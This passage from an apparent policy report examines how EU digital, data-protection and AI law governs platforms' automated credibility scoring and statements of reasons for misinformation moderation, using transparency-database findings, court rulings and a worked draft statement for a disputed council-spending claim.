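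Ranking is a harder case. If a platform combines the credibility score with hundreds of other inputs and the council post ends up low in people's feeds, the platform could call this ordinary ranking, which needs no individual statement. Article 27 would still require the platform to describe the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, but the poster wouldn't learn how the score affected the post.

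Article 17 doesn't mention labels, but the European Commission's *API and Schema*, which sets out the form for submitting statements to the public database, lists "Labelled content" as a visibility restriction alongside removal and demotion. The form can't extend the regulation, but this suggests the Commission expects statements for at least some labels. A platform would be safer sending a statement when it labels content.

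### Complaints and error rates

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's own system. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. The platform can fully automate the original restriction, but it must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not "solely on the basis of automated means".

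Supervision doesn't guarantee a fresh judgement. If the person handling the complaint sees the same score and rationale as the first reviewer, and opens only the accounts, they may well make the same mistake. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute settlement body for free or for a nominal fee, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* says that platforms reversed about 50 million (30%) of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the law's first two years. Appealed decisions aren't a random sample of all platform decisions, and the figure also covers online marketplaces and many kinds of decisions unrelated to misinformation.

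Article 15 requires a report at least once a year on any automated moderation, including its purposes, its safeguards and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". It sets no method for calculating these indicators. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 27% of the flags were right, but the system's error rate over all posts was 5.1%, and a platform could publish the error rate alone. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break the indicators down by official EU language, which would help a reviewer of Polish posts more than a single average.

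### What the public database shows

Under Article 24(5), online platforms other than micro and small enterprises must submit their statements to a public database without undue delay, with personal data removed. In early September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, and classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) is an early analysis of 131 million statements that very large platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. More than half came from Google Shopping, so totals for the whole database reveal little about social media. Platforms cited their own terms in 99.8% of cases and illegality in 0.2%.

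The field for facts and circumstances mostly contained stock text. Google Shopping used one template in 99.5% of its statements. TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5% of its statements, saying it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for accounts and one for content ("This content was determined to violate terms of use"). AliExpress was more specific. For example, it told one seller that a product had the wrong brand name. Kaushal and colleagues doubt that generic text lets users build a case for redress, but leave open whether it breaks the law.

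The data also understated demotion. Platforms labelled 0.08% of visibility restrictions "demoted", and only Facebook and Instagram used that label. Another 8% were labelled "other", and the most common descriptions there were that a video was not eligible for recommendation in the For You feed and that a post had limited distribution. Those two descriptions made up about 7% of all visibility restrictions, so a researcher who searched only for "demoted" would have missed nearly all posts whose reach a platform had reduced.

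Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million statements of reasons from eight social platforms between September 2023 and January 2024. TikTok submitted more than half of them. Platforms applied 99% of the decisions uniformly across the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Automated detection was associated with faster action, while decisions limited to one country were more likely to involve manual detection and long delays. In France, for example, TikTok's median delay was more than 30 days. These correlations don't show that automation improved moderation or even made it faster, because people may have received the harder cases.

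X's reporting was inconsistent. It reported that it moderated everything manually and on the same day, although its transparency reports mention automated tools. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days. According to Papaevangelou and Votta, Trujillo and colleagues found that X had submitted 466,000 statements but reported more than 2 million moderation actions for the same period. None of the eight platforms in Papaevangelou and Votta's study stated the language of the content, so researchers couldn't use the database to check whether automated moderation was worse in some languages than in others.

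The European Commission changed the form on 1 July 2025. One optional keyword now covers misinformation, disinformation and foreign information manipulation, so an honest mistake about a council's spending can get the same tag as a foreign influence campaign. The language field is still optional. But the form's categories and keywords now match those in a new standard template for transparency reports, which the Commission says makes the forms and the reports easier to compare. That should make a contradiction like X's easier to find.

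### How a complete form can leave a score unexplained

Article 17 requires platforms to give reasons for a restriction, and a credibility score is only one step towards that decision. The database form has no field for a score, a threshold, a model version or a list of evidence. Two posts scoring 0.02 and 0.29 can get identical statements of reasons, although the second barely qualified for a flag. Papaevangelou and Votta similarly describe the statements as justifying decisions without explaining how platforms made them.

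The two automation fields are also too vague to distinguish a careful check from overreliance. Platforms state whether automated means detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. If a reviewer spends an hour checking the council claim before applying the label, the decision is not automated, but a platform could give the same answer when a reviewer accepts the flag after three seconds.

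The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the public copy in the database leaves out the moderated content and the user's options for redress, which the Commission considers relevant only to the person who receives the statement. Kaushal and colleagues had criticised the missing redress information because Article 17 requires it. The user's own copy must still include it, but an outsider can't check from the database whether it does.

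Without the post, nobody can use the database to judge whether a claim was false. A researcher could apply for access to the underlying content under Article 40. Individual statements remain searchable for 180 days and downloadable in daily files for 540 days. The Commission then moves the files to internal storage, so a fact-checker investigating an old label may need the platform's cooperation.

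### Enforcement so far

Compact reports that the Commission's first major fine under the DSA was €120 million, imposed on X in 2025. It concerned X's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, not its statements of reasons. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* records a further investigation of X, opened on 26 January 2026, but neither the fine nor the investigation settles how specific a statement of reasons has to be.

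In October 2025 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta's appeal systems for Facebook and Instagram didn't allow users to give explanations or supporting evidence. This matters a good deal for misinformation. The council claim, for example, would have kept its wrong rating if the appeal form had no place to attach the register of contracts.

### Explanations under data protection law

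Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can entitle people to a fuller explanation, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects.

In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection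 authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

All three conditions can be in doubt for a credibility score. The score may depend only on the claim and the evidence, but a post linked to an account is usually personal data, and some systems also use the account's history. Ranking one post lower probably doesn't affect its author as seriously as losing a loan, but suspending the account of someone who earns a living from it might.

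These rules can apply even when a human reviews the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on that score. By analogy, a vendor might owe the user an explanation if a platform nearly always follows its scores and the effects are serious enough.

Where the right applies, the words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. A rationale written only from the text and the score, as in TRACE, probably wouldn't meet that requirement. The following statement might, if the operator had tested it by rerunning the scorer: "Your account has three earlier posts rated False. Without them, this post would have scored 0.45 and we would not have demoted it."

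### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules on logs and explanations, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

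Ordinary credibility scoring for newsrooms and platforms isn't on that list, which covers areas such as hiring, credit, policing and the courts. The intended use matters more than the technology, so the same verifier could become high-risk if a vendor sold it to the police to judge the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. The list also includes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. A scorer that checks political claims doesn't have that purpose merely because its labels might affect some voters, though an operator working on elections should take legal advice.

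The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until then, an organisation that keeps full records of its credibility scores will usually do so voluntarily.

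Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets a transparency rule that applies regardless of risk class. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newsroom that publishes the system's rationales without reviewing them would have to label them as AI-generated.

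### A draft statement for the council claim

Suppose another user posts the council sentence on 16 May, two days after reviewer 7 rated it False. The platform's software recognises the claim, adds the label and demotes the post. The table shows a draft statement of reasons alongside the further information a fact-checker would need to check the same decision.

| Article 17 element | Draft text for the user | What the fact-checker still needs |
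|---|---|---|
| Restriction | "From 16 May we label your post False and show it lower in feeds across the EEA, for as long as the rating stands." | The date of the original post and the reason for selecting the claim |
| Facts | "You wrote that the council doubled its spending on consultants last year. Page 31 of its accounts shows a rise from 2.0 to 2.6 million. We acted on our own initiative." | The news report that supports the claim, the search terms and the missing register of contracts |
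| Automation | "Software flagged this claim and a fact-checker rated it. Software then matched your post to that rating and applied the restriction." | The score of 0.20, the threshold, the causes of doubt, the model version, and evidence that the verifier used the accounts |
| Legal ground | "None. We do not consider your post illegal." | Nothing |
| Contractual ground | "Section 4 of our terms allows us to label and demote posts that repeat a claim rated False. Your second sentence repeats one." | The definition of False, and why "Missing context" did not fit |
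| Redress | "You can complain free of charge for six months and attach evidence. You can also use a certified dispute body or go to court." | A way to receive that evidence and reopen the rating |

The draft gives the user something to contest and shows a moderator the rule and the sentence that breaks it. It is also short enough for the database, whose facts field alone allows 5,000 characters. Software could fill in most of it from the internal record, so the number of posts is a weak reason to use stock text.

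The statement doesn't need to include the score. Most users would have no use for the number, and a user who learned that the threshold was 0.30 might reword a false post until it passed. But if the facts had ended with "We did not find the register of contracts", the user would have known what to send.

The second user may also depend on someone else's complaint. When the first poster supplied the register, the rating changed to Missing context. Article 20 requires a platform to reverse an unfounded decision for the person who complained, but doesn't mention others whose posts carry the same rating. The platform should therefore store the rating's identifier with every statement that relies on it, so that it can apply one correction to all of them.
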